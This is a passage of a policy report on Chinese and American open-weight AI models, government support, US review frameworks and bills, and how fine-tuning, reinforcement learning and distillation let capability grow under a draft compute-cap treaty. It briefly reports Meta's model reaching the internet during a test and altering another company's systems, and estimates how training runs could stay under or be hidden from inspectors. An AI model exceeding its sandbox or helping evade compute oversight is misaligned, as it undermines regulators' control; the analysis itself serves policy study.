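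| Model | Developer | Released | Largest version: total weights (active per token) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 28 July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT |

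MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that let people use, alter and redistribute software with few conditions. Moonshot's modified version requires the largest commercial users to credit the company. Earlier Chinese licences were tighter. DeepSeek's original terms for V3, for example, restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Looser terms help a model spread because companies can build products on it without negotiating a licence.

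By December 2025 more than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing strong models. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, 22 Chinese open-weight releases ranked above the best American one, gpt-oss-120B. DeepSeek released V4 in spring 2026, and Zhipu followed with GLM-5.2 by the summer. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July, a day early. Sharma cites independent measures that place K3 within one generation of the leading American models.

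Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on the day the WAICO agreement was signed, the day before Xi spoke. DigiChina's editors called the timing "seemingly coordinated", and it may have been. But a company with a new model would also have wanted to show it at the country's biggest AI fair, and Samm Sacks, who visited Moonshot's stand, wrote in the same forum that it was rather bare.

Several counts show that people adopted these models quickly, but each measures something different. Most come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. Meinhardt and colleagues, who report these figures, warn that no single source can show how widely an open model is used. A download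 count rises each time a server fetches the same files again, and it doesn't show whether anyone used them. The figures also leave out much of China, where the government has blocked Hugging Face and developers use local sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Counting derivatives, the modified versions that people upload, gives a better idea of how many developers build on a model. In September 2025, 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on a Chinese model. Cheung and Wang, citing an American congressional commission, put the total for Qwen at more than 100,000. The count is a poor guide to commercial use, because one enthusiast can upload dozens of variants that nobody else runs. It is more useful for assessing a compute cap, because each derivative is a public model that somebody outside the original company has trained further or altered. China's industry ministry uses downloads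 instead, and reported in March that Chinese open models had led the world in downloads over the past year, according to China Daily (2026).

### Why companies publish

DeepSeek's success showed its rivals that an open release could build a company's reputation. Zhipu had kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, who directs product strategy there, told an interviewer quoted by Cheung and Wang that R1 convinced the leadership that a company could become famous by giving its model away and still earn money from paid access and partnerships. Li said, "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June 2025.

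Li's other reason was trust abroad. American customers would not send their data to a Chinese company's servers, so Zhipu could not reach that market with a closed model. Customers can run an open model on their own machines, and Zhipu never sees their data. This motive is particular to Chinese companies and would remain even if the state stopped promoting open source.

Alibaba makes money from its open models through cloud computing. Sharma describes Qwen as a way to draw customers to Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about $17 billion a year of new infrastructure. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, and Meinhardt and colleagues think such decisions could bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large clouds of their own, so they work with other companies' data centres and with clients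 who want to run a model on their own premises.

Moonshot gives away the weights of Kimi K3 but also sells access to the model. The model's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, which stops cloud companies from reselling it at scale without paying. Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release, but one startup's results over a few weeks don't show that sales from open models can fund their successors.

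Liang, DeepSeek's founder, seems to care less about revenue than the others. At a 2026 meeting with investors, he reportedly put pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, ahead of profit. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, which relays a report by the state-owned outlet Yicai, he also expected to keep DeepSeek's most advanced models open and saw no conflict between that and making money. The remarks come from a leaked document that the newsletter The Low Down described as "claiming to be" a transcript of the meeting. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, called them "widely attributed" to Liang. DeepSeek suspended a second funding round days after the remarks spread online, which suggests that the company took the leak seriously.

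Other Chinese companies faced the same market but kept their best models closed. In August 2026 Cheung and Wang reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, still had not opened its Doubao models. Alibaba published most of the Qwen family but sold access to one of its strongest models, Qwen 3 Max, without releasing the weights. According to Chinese press reports cited by Cheung and Wang, Alibaba's engineers argued for full release in January 2026, while managers wanted the revenue from paid access. In 2025 MERICS had observed that many companies across the industry made a similar compromise, opening slightly older models and holding back the newest.

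### Scarce chips and the compute gap

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Cheung and Wang interpret China's support for open weights as a hedge against those controls. Webster points out that a company with few chips struggles to train its next model while serving millions of users. If it publishes the weights, users can run the model on their own hardware or rent it from someone else, and the company can use more of its own chips for training. Outside developers also find faults, write tools and adapt the model to new uses without being paid.

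Liang reportedly told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He was raising money to buy chips, so he may have exaggerated somewhat, but other figures also show a large gap. The World Internet Conference (2026), a Chinese-led international body, puts China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.59 million PFLOPS. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the speed of an H100, so the whole country had roughly the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s. That is about 8% of Epoch AI's estimate of world sales, and slightly less than the 1.7 million that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI alone could use. According to the congressional commission, the four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion.

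The shortage limits the size of Chinese models. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports Liang's estimate that the world's largest models have about 800 billion active weights, while the most advanced Chinese ones have tens of billions. A model with 800 billion active weights would take about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V3, by the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D. That is more than twenty times V3's total. Liang said that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent all of its new funding on computing.

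Public weights also help Chinese chip makers. Nvidia's strongest defence against competitors is CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Rewriting a model for another company's chips takes time, and few developers do so unless they have to. When a popular model is public, any chip maker can adapt its own hardware and software to run it. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Sharma reports that eight Chinese chip makers had DeepSeek's spring 2026 model running on the day it came out. DeepSeek also works with Huawei on software that reduces its reliance on CUDA, reportedly with a loss of only 1 to 2% in performance.

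These gains are mostly in inference. MERICS reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had found Huawei's best chip at the time inadequate for training, and that Huawei's chips were especially unsuitable for large training runs. Liang reportedly said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, and that production capacity remains limited. Open weights help China get more out of its computing power and build demand for its own chips, but they don't supply the computing power needed to train a much larger model.

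The hedge reading is a persuasive explanation of why officials like open weights now, but it explains the policy's origin less well, since the State Council adopted the open-source principle five years before the chip controls began. More likely, the controls gave officials a new and stronger reason to continue a policy they already had.

### How far "state-backed" fits

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support played a substantial role in the success of China's open-weight models but was not the only cause. Much of that support improved the quality of the models, which benefits closed models just as much. The state paid for the universities and public research that trained China's AI engineers, and it supported the building of computing centres. Support aimed specifically at openness is much more limited. It consists of academic credit, some local grants, official praise,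 a place in foreign policy and permission to publish.

The order of events also suggests that the state did not play a large role in DeepSeek's early releases. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention, and the state AI fund bought its stake in 2026, more than a year after R1 came out. Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support. Zhipu is closer to the state, since it grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and has state investors, but Li Zixuan credited DeepSeek's example for the decision to open Zhipu's models. Under the same national policy, ByteDance and Alibaba's managers chose to keep some models closed.

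These releases are therefore "state-backed" in the sense that the government encouraged and allowed them. The term would be misleading if it implied that the government paid for most of them or chose which models to publish, and no public evidence shows that the government ordered any particular release. The term fits the releases of late 2026 better than those of early 2025, because the state now owns part of DeepSeek and has built its AI diplomacy around open models.

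State backing could also end. Meinhardt and colleagues think that a serious AI accident or security threat could lead the government to restrict open releases quickly, and officials have already discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Schaefer expects companies to find closed models more tempting as training grows more expensive and they need more revenue to pay for it. Sacra cites a report that DeepSeek, China's best-known open-weight developer, raised another $15.9 billion in October 2026, so it can put off deciding whether to close its models for longer than most of its rivals.

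## How the US government supports open releases

By the same broad definition, American open-weight releases have been state-backed since 23 July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommendations to federal agencies that includes a short section encouraging open models. Earlier policy was less supportive. President Biden's executive order on AI said little about open models, except that they would need testing before release, like closed ones, if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This account comes from Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, a commentary whose author had helped the research institute Ai2 write its advice to the White House. Biden's Commerce Department later published a report more favorable to open models, but it had little power to set policy. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

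### What the AI Action Plan recommends

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, a public library of AI laws and policies, gives four reasons for supporting open models. Startups can build on them without depending on one supplier. Businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send to an outside company. Academic researchers often need a model's weights and training data to do rigorous experiments. Open models could also become global standards in parts of business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The plan's section on open models doesn't mention China, but it calls for leading open models "founded on American values". Interconnects reports that American startups working with open models mostly used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at the time.

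Under the plan, the decision to publish is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's role is only to create a supportive environment. A president who later agreed to limit the publication of weights would have to reverse that position.

The most original of the plan's five recommended actions concerns the market for computing power. According to Interconnects, anyone who wants about 1,000 chips at a low price often has to rent them for two or three years. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the 2,048 chips behind DeepSeek-V3 for two years would cost about $72 million, nearly thirteen times as much as the training run. Under the plan, agencies would work with industry on spot and forward markets, like those for commodities, so that a small laboratory could rent chips briefly or fix a price in advance.

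The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot programme that gives researchers computing time, data and access to models. The plan calls for more help from technology companies and for a permanent organisation to run the programme. It also calls for the White House science office to write a new national plan for AI research, and for a Commerce Department agency to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

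None of these actions comes with dedicated funding. The White House depends on Congress for new funds, though its priorities influence how agencies spend what they have. Even a well-funded NAIRR might not produce a strong open model, because it gives small amounts of computing to many researchers, while a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place. Interconnects describes this as one of the biggest problems in research funding, and argues that somebody has to pay for organisations dedicated to releasing strong open models, since few American companies earn much from doing so. FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) points out that the plan also doesn't encourage federal agencies to use open models themselves, although the president of Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, had suggested using government purchasing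 rules for that purpose.

### What the government and companies did next

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $75 million for Ai2 to build fully open models for scientific research, and Nvidia is providing another $77 million in support. Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. The NSF's share is about what Shenzhen spends on computing vouchers in a year. It would cover about thirteen training runs the size of V3, excluding staff costs, but only a small part of the cost of a model on the scale of Grok 4. The NSF also invited proposals for a permanent centre to run NAIRR.

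Other agencies took less expensive steps. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, made Meta's Llama models available to all agencies, partly filling the gap FedScoop had noticed. That autumn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and rated them behind American ones in performance and security. The Action Plan had asked CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Chinese Communist Party talking points.

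These measures don't form a sustained programme. The House Science Committee's charter for a January 2026 hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), still treated the plan as a source of ideas for future legislation. In August 2026 the White House issued a national security strategy for science and technology that names 15 critical areas. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the strategy covers twelve subfields of AI but never mentions open weights or open-source software. The omission may mean little, since the strategy describes its lists as incomplete and the science office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

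American companies meanwhile published models for their own reasons. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B and a smaller version on 5 August 2025, less than two weeks after the Action Plan appeared. The plan deserves little credit for this, because OpenAI had announced in March that it would release an open-weight model, and no public evidence shows that the government paid for it or requested it. Nvidia, another leading American developer of open models, publishes the Nemotron family, and the startup Reflection AI also builds open models. Meta sold its Muse Spark 1.1 model only as a closed service from July 2026, but planned to release the weights of version 1.2, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. In all these cases, the government helped mainly by endorsing openness and not interfering.

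### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 that approval came into doubt. Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for what they saw as illegitimate distillation of American closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) reported that the companies responded with an open letter on 24 July. More soon signed, and the version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 200 companies and other organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

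Much of the letter makes an economic case that open models let organisations choose a cheap model for a simple job, keep control of their data, and avoid dependence on one supplier. The signatories' most serious argument concerns security. They argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar strength to find and fix weaknesses. Closed models can also fail or be breached in ways that outsiders can't detect, so relying on a few of them concentrates a country's risk. The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they still oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They also ask for computing power for startups and researchers, which the Action Plan had recommended a year earlier without specifying a sum.

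Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Amodei denied ever calling for a ban on open weights and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

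Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not address two serious dangers. The first is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has. That government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so a rule about published models would not cover it. The second is misuse or loss of control, and the people likely to attempt a biological attack are not legitimate American businesses. Amodei proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

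Amodei's best answer to the letter's security argument concerns biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years. Giving both sides the same model would then favour the attackers. Amodei did not claim to know that this was true, and wanted tests before release to settle it.

Both sides had money at stake, because Anthropic competes with open models and Nvidia profits from them. Tom's Hardware notes that users who run open models on their own machines don't have in-house AI chips like those Google and Amazon design, which makes them natural customers for Nvidia.

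The two sides agree on more than their quarrel suggested, since both reject a ban and favour targeted measures against unlawful distillation. They disagree mainly over what a developer should have to show before publishing a model. Waiting for demonstrated harm is easier to defend for a closed model, which its owner can switch off, than for open weights, which nobody can recall. But the tests Amodei proposes would have to be global and include China, a practical weakness acknowledged in the reply. If only the United States required them, American open models could be delayed while Chinese developers kept releasing theirs.

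Neither text proposes a limit on training compute. But the day after Amodei's reply, Anthropic joined more than 1,100 AI company employees in asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI, Axios reported. A compute cap could be one such tool, though the petition's supporters may have had others in mind.

### Why the federal review leaves open models out

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system to test advanced models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the tests can build on work by CAISI, which already had agreements with major developers. Officials showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. The government gets 30 days to review such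 a model, and the developer must limit its own employees' access during that time. The framework excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release.

Outsiders know of the exemption only from people who attended the briefings. The White House still had not published the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its coverage as unclear. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) describe a narrower exemption, for open models made by American companies. The difference has little practical effect, because a Chinese developer would have no reason to volunteer for review.

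The exemption may also be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending review to open models. Xinhua adds that an exempt model might face review later if its capabilities jumped. Its weights could already be public by then.

The White House has not explained the exclusion. One likely reason, Tech Brew suggests, is that a government check of an open model's safeguards would achieve little, because anyone can download the model and remove them. Competition may be another reason. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of Chinese models. A review that covered American open models but not Chinese ones would also burden the companies the Action Plan set out to help.

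MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that testing should include open models, using Meta as an example. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing 1.1 and exempting 1.2, since publishing a model's weights doesn't make it safer.

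MacCarthy responds to the point about safeguards by saying that people can strip them from closed models too. A better reply is that a review need not depend on safeguards. Testers could switch them off, measure what the model can do without them, and tell the developer before it publishes. For an open model, the results can change what the public receives only if they arrive before release. The framework instead applies this review to closed models, even though their owners can correct or withdraw them later.

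Closed developers also face pressure to cooperate with the framework, which MacCarthy calls voluntary in name only because the government could use export controls against a company that refused. It used them in June, forcing two Anthropic models offline for nearly three weeks. An open developer avoids the review and, once people have copied the weights, the risk of a shutdown. This gives companies a small incentive to publish their weights, although a one-month delay probably matters less to them than the sales they would lose.

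In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), which might fill part of the gap. The six include Meta and Nvidia, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). Auditors could examine how a company decides to publish weights, but an audit would not by itself prevent a release.

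### Proposals to restrict models by country

The administration has considered several ways to deal with Chinese open models. Axios describes a draft policy from 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access to them except under licence. Security officials also discussed an advisory against using Chinese models. The advisory comes closest to a warning label, since it would tell users where a model came from and let them decide whether to use it.

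Fear of hidden flaws is one reason for a restriction, but there are two others. Losing American customers would remove one of Zhipu's reasons to publish its weights, and Chinese companies would lose some of the rewards of distilling American models. MacCarthy would rather make access to the American market depend on safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from, which would give China a reason to cooperate.

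The objection to a ban is that it would mostly affect people who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who points out that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so attackers abroad would download them anyway. MacCarthy replies that American law can reach the main hosting sites and cloud companies, and that driving a dangerous model underground would at least keep it from ordinary users. Pressure on hosting companies could greatly reduce commercial use, but it would do little against a foreign state or a determined group with its own chips. It would also hurt many American startups because, as Chan told Axios, the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same ones.

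*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. It describes a milder response that combines bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences. In one such defence, Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that could help them extract the model's reasoning.

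### Whether bills in Congress would cover open releases

The most explicit provision is in an older proposal that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It would prohibit developers from deploying a covered model, "including open-source release", unless they joined a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

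The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also apply to open releases. It defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, and it lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the Commerce Secretary could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model. Such an order could stop a planned release but could not recall weights that had already been released.

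The bill's threshold is too high to cover many open models. It applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times the estimated training compute of gpt-oss-120B. A model with 50 billion active weights, in line with Liang's description of the most advanced Chinese models, would need more than 300 trillion training tokens to reach it, over twenty times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. But a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026) confirms that officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so steadily more capable models would fall below it as training grew more efficient. Trahan, a Democratic representative who co-led the original bill, has since revised it. The new version has no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*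 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The requirement would also cover publishing a model's weights, unless the bill defines release narrowly.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters in both parties, would have government staff test models before any deployment, inside or outside the company. This would include open-weight releases, which the Commerce Secretary could block. The draft also comes closest to a compute cap. Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow or the "inputs" to development, which would presumably include compute. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, and developers could publish many models in that time.

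The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). The ban depends on what a system can do, so releasing the weights would not obviously exempt a developer, but enforcing the ban against people who already had copies would be much harder. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026.

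### American and Chinese support compared

The US and Chinese governments both encourage open releases and generally let companies decide what to publish, but China also uses state investment, local subsidies, public-sector customers and diplomacy. The United States offers research grants and some access to computing, and its review exempts open models. China's government could probably stop releases faster, since American officials would have to abandon a published policy and might need a new law. The countries' companies differ even more than their policies. American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones but keep most of their best models closed. If a leading American company reversed that choice, it could publish a model trained with much more compute than any Chinese developer could obtain, and current federal policy would do little to stop it.

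## How public weights let capability grow under a cap

Anyone who downloads a public model can get better results from it without repeating the expensive original training run. They can fine-tune it on examples, train it by trial and error, train it on a stronger model's answers, or leave the weights unchanged and spend more compute on each question. The table compares an example of each method with the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires approval for training runs of 10²² FLOP or more and bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP.

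| Route | What goes in | Example | Compute | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Questions with good answers | One billion tokens, 37 billion active weights | 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Counts as training, needs no approval |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions with checkable answers | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP by chip-hours, perhaps 2 × 10²² by tokens | Counts as training, close to the ban |
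| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | 32-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Only the student's training counts |
| More inference | Extra compute for each question | Sixteen answers of 10,000 tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per question | Does not count |

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts with a set of questions and good answers to them. The training program adjusts the weights to make each good answer more likely, by the same procedure as in the first training run, so the formula 6 × N × D still applies. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and one billion tokens of examples, it gives:

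6 × (37 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens, enough text to fill several thousand books, would use a forty-fifth of the compute set by the Monitored Threshold. At the speed DeepSeek reached when it trained V3, this would take fewer than 200 chip-hours, and renting the chips would cost less than $400. The owner could fine-tune on 45 billion tokens before needing anyone's approval, and on 450 billion before reaching the ban. Very few people have that many good examples, so an owner will usually run out of data long before reaching either limit.

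Fine-tuning works well for teaching a format, a manner or a narrow skill that the examples demonstrate. It works less well for teaching reasoning when the examples are human-written answers. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of how it built R1, people often leave out the steps where they checked or rethought their work, so a model trained on their answers doesn't learn those steps. CFG also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and warns that standard tests often miss such damage.

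### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or coding tasks with tests, but it needs no worked solutions. DeepSeek first tried it at full scale on R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. It started from V3's base model, which is V3 before any post-training, and had the model write 16 answers to each question. A program scored the answers, and the training then made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The strength of the adjustment depends on an answer's "advantage", A, which compares its score r with those of the whole group:

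A = (r − mean of the 16 scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training can therefore only build on correct answers the model already gives sometimes.

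V3's base model had enough of them. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and built R1 with alternating rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. V3 and R1 share that base, so the difference between their scores comes from post-training:

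| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| SimpleQA (recalling facts) | 24.9% | 30.1% |

Maths and programming improved most, because a program can check the answers. Software repair gained less, which DeepSeek attributes to slow tests that had kept it from using much reinforcement learning on such tasks. That obstacle has since shrunk. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it also released AgentEnv, a system for running large numbers of isolated practice environments (吕, 2026, *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*). Other developers can now use it on any open model.

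DeepSeek reports 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 cost $294,000, about 5% of the bill for V3. If the chips ran at between a third and a half of the H100's peak speed, the compute was:

147,000 × 3,600 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × (⅓ to ½) ≈ 1.7 to 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP

That exceeds the draft's post-training limit, but the limit applies to each run separately. R1-Zero took 1.2 to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, so the draft would ban it. R1's own training took 0.5 to 0.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which American and Chinese inspectors could approve.

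These estimates are probably too high. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time writing answers one token at a time, mostly waiting for data from memory. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps of 512 each). If they averaged 10,000 tokens, the total was 53 billion tokens. Each token takes about two operations per active weight to write and six to learn from, so the training would have used about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, or somewhat more with the extra work that long texts require. That is about a sixth of the limit. The draft counts operations actually done, which favours the lower figure, but inspectors who knew only the chip-hours could not confirm it.

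Reinforcement learning is also becoming cheaper. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a method for training research agents, which search for information and write reports. Training cost about $1,700, while an earlier method with similar performance cost more than $30,000. More detailed scoring let the model improve in 140 steps instead of 1,900. The reinforcement learning took 750 chip-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which would be only 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP even at full speed. Under the draft, anyone could repeat that work without telling the inspectors.

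### How much the base model matters

Additional reinforcement learning eventually yields smaller gains in capability. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) spent more than 400,000 chip-hours comparing training methods, including 100,000 on a single run, about as many as R1-Zero's run used. Performance followed an S-shaped curve that flattened out at a plateau, whose height depended on the method and was greater for larger models. The curves were regular enough to predict the outcome of a long run from a short one. A developer could therefore use small, unreported runs to decide which larger run would justify applying to the inspectors or trying to hide it from them.

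The starting model also influences which problems become solvable. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) tested eighteen post-training runs from two small starting models on up to 1,532 competition maths problems. Runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same hard problems, but improvements were only weakly correlated between the two starting models (0.25). One of the two was a version of the other that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so distillation seems to change what later reinforcement learning can add.

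Some researchers go further and argue that the base model sets a hard limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured how many problems a model solves at least once given many attempts. The paper concludes that, by that measure, reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond what its base could already do, though it makes the model succeed more often on the first attempt. A version of the same seven-billion-weight base model that was distilled from R1 did better than the base at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned new ways of reasoning from R1.

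Later results fit a hard ceiling less well. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compared four open models before and after post-training and sorted tasks by whether a model always, sometimes, or never solved them. In a test of using software tools over several steps, the share of tasks that Google's Gemma 4 12B never solved fell from 53% to 26% after post-training. In a simulated online shop, that share rose from 22% to 45%, although the share the model always solved also rose, from zero to 14%. The other three models changed in the same directions on both tests. Because post-training usually mixes several methods, these results can't show what reinforcement learning does alone, but they give regulators no reason to treat the base model's best score as a safe upper limit.

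### Distillation

Distillation can make a model more capable than it could become on its own by training it on a stronger model's answers. A developer has the stronger model, the teacher, answer many questions, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes another model, the student, on the rest. DeepSeek collected 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. About 600,000 of them showed step-by-step reasoning from a model partway through R1's training. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the examples, making two or three passes through the data. Fine-tuning the student with 32 billion weights took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, at most a quarter of the Monitored Threshold.

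DeepSeek also tried training the 32-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning alone. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that this version averaged 58.45 across the tests, while the distilled version averaged 71.55. The French company Mistral ran a similar comparison with a 24-billion-weight model and found a much smaller advantage for distillation, 60.71 against 58.91. Results from two companies are too few to predict how large a gain distillation will give.

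The most telling result for a compute cap comes from V3's own base model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on the same 800,000 examples before R1's final round of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model scored 78.1% on the AIME, level with the 77.9% that R1-Zero had reached through reinforcement learning alone. At the speed of V3's original training, the fine-tuning would have taken between 1,600 and 2,400 chip-hours, while R1-Zero needed 101,000. Copying good ways to reason therefore takes about 2% of the chip time needed to find them. One developer with permission for a large run could publish the resulting model, and everybody else could copy much of the gain in runs too small to need approval.

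The draft would count only the compute used to fine-tune the student, but it would still limit distillation indirectly. If nobody may train a stronger teacher, students can catch up with the best existing models but can't easily pass them. How much public models could improve after the cut-off date would then depend partly on whether their developers could still learn from closed models.

### The 2026 disputes over closed models

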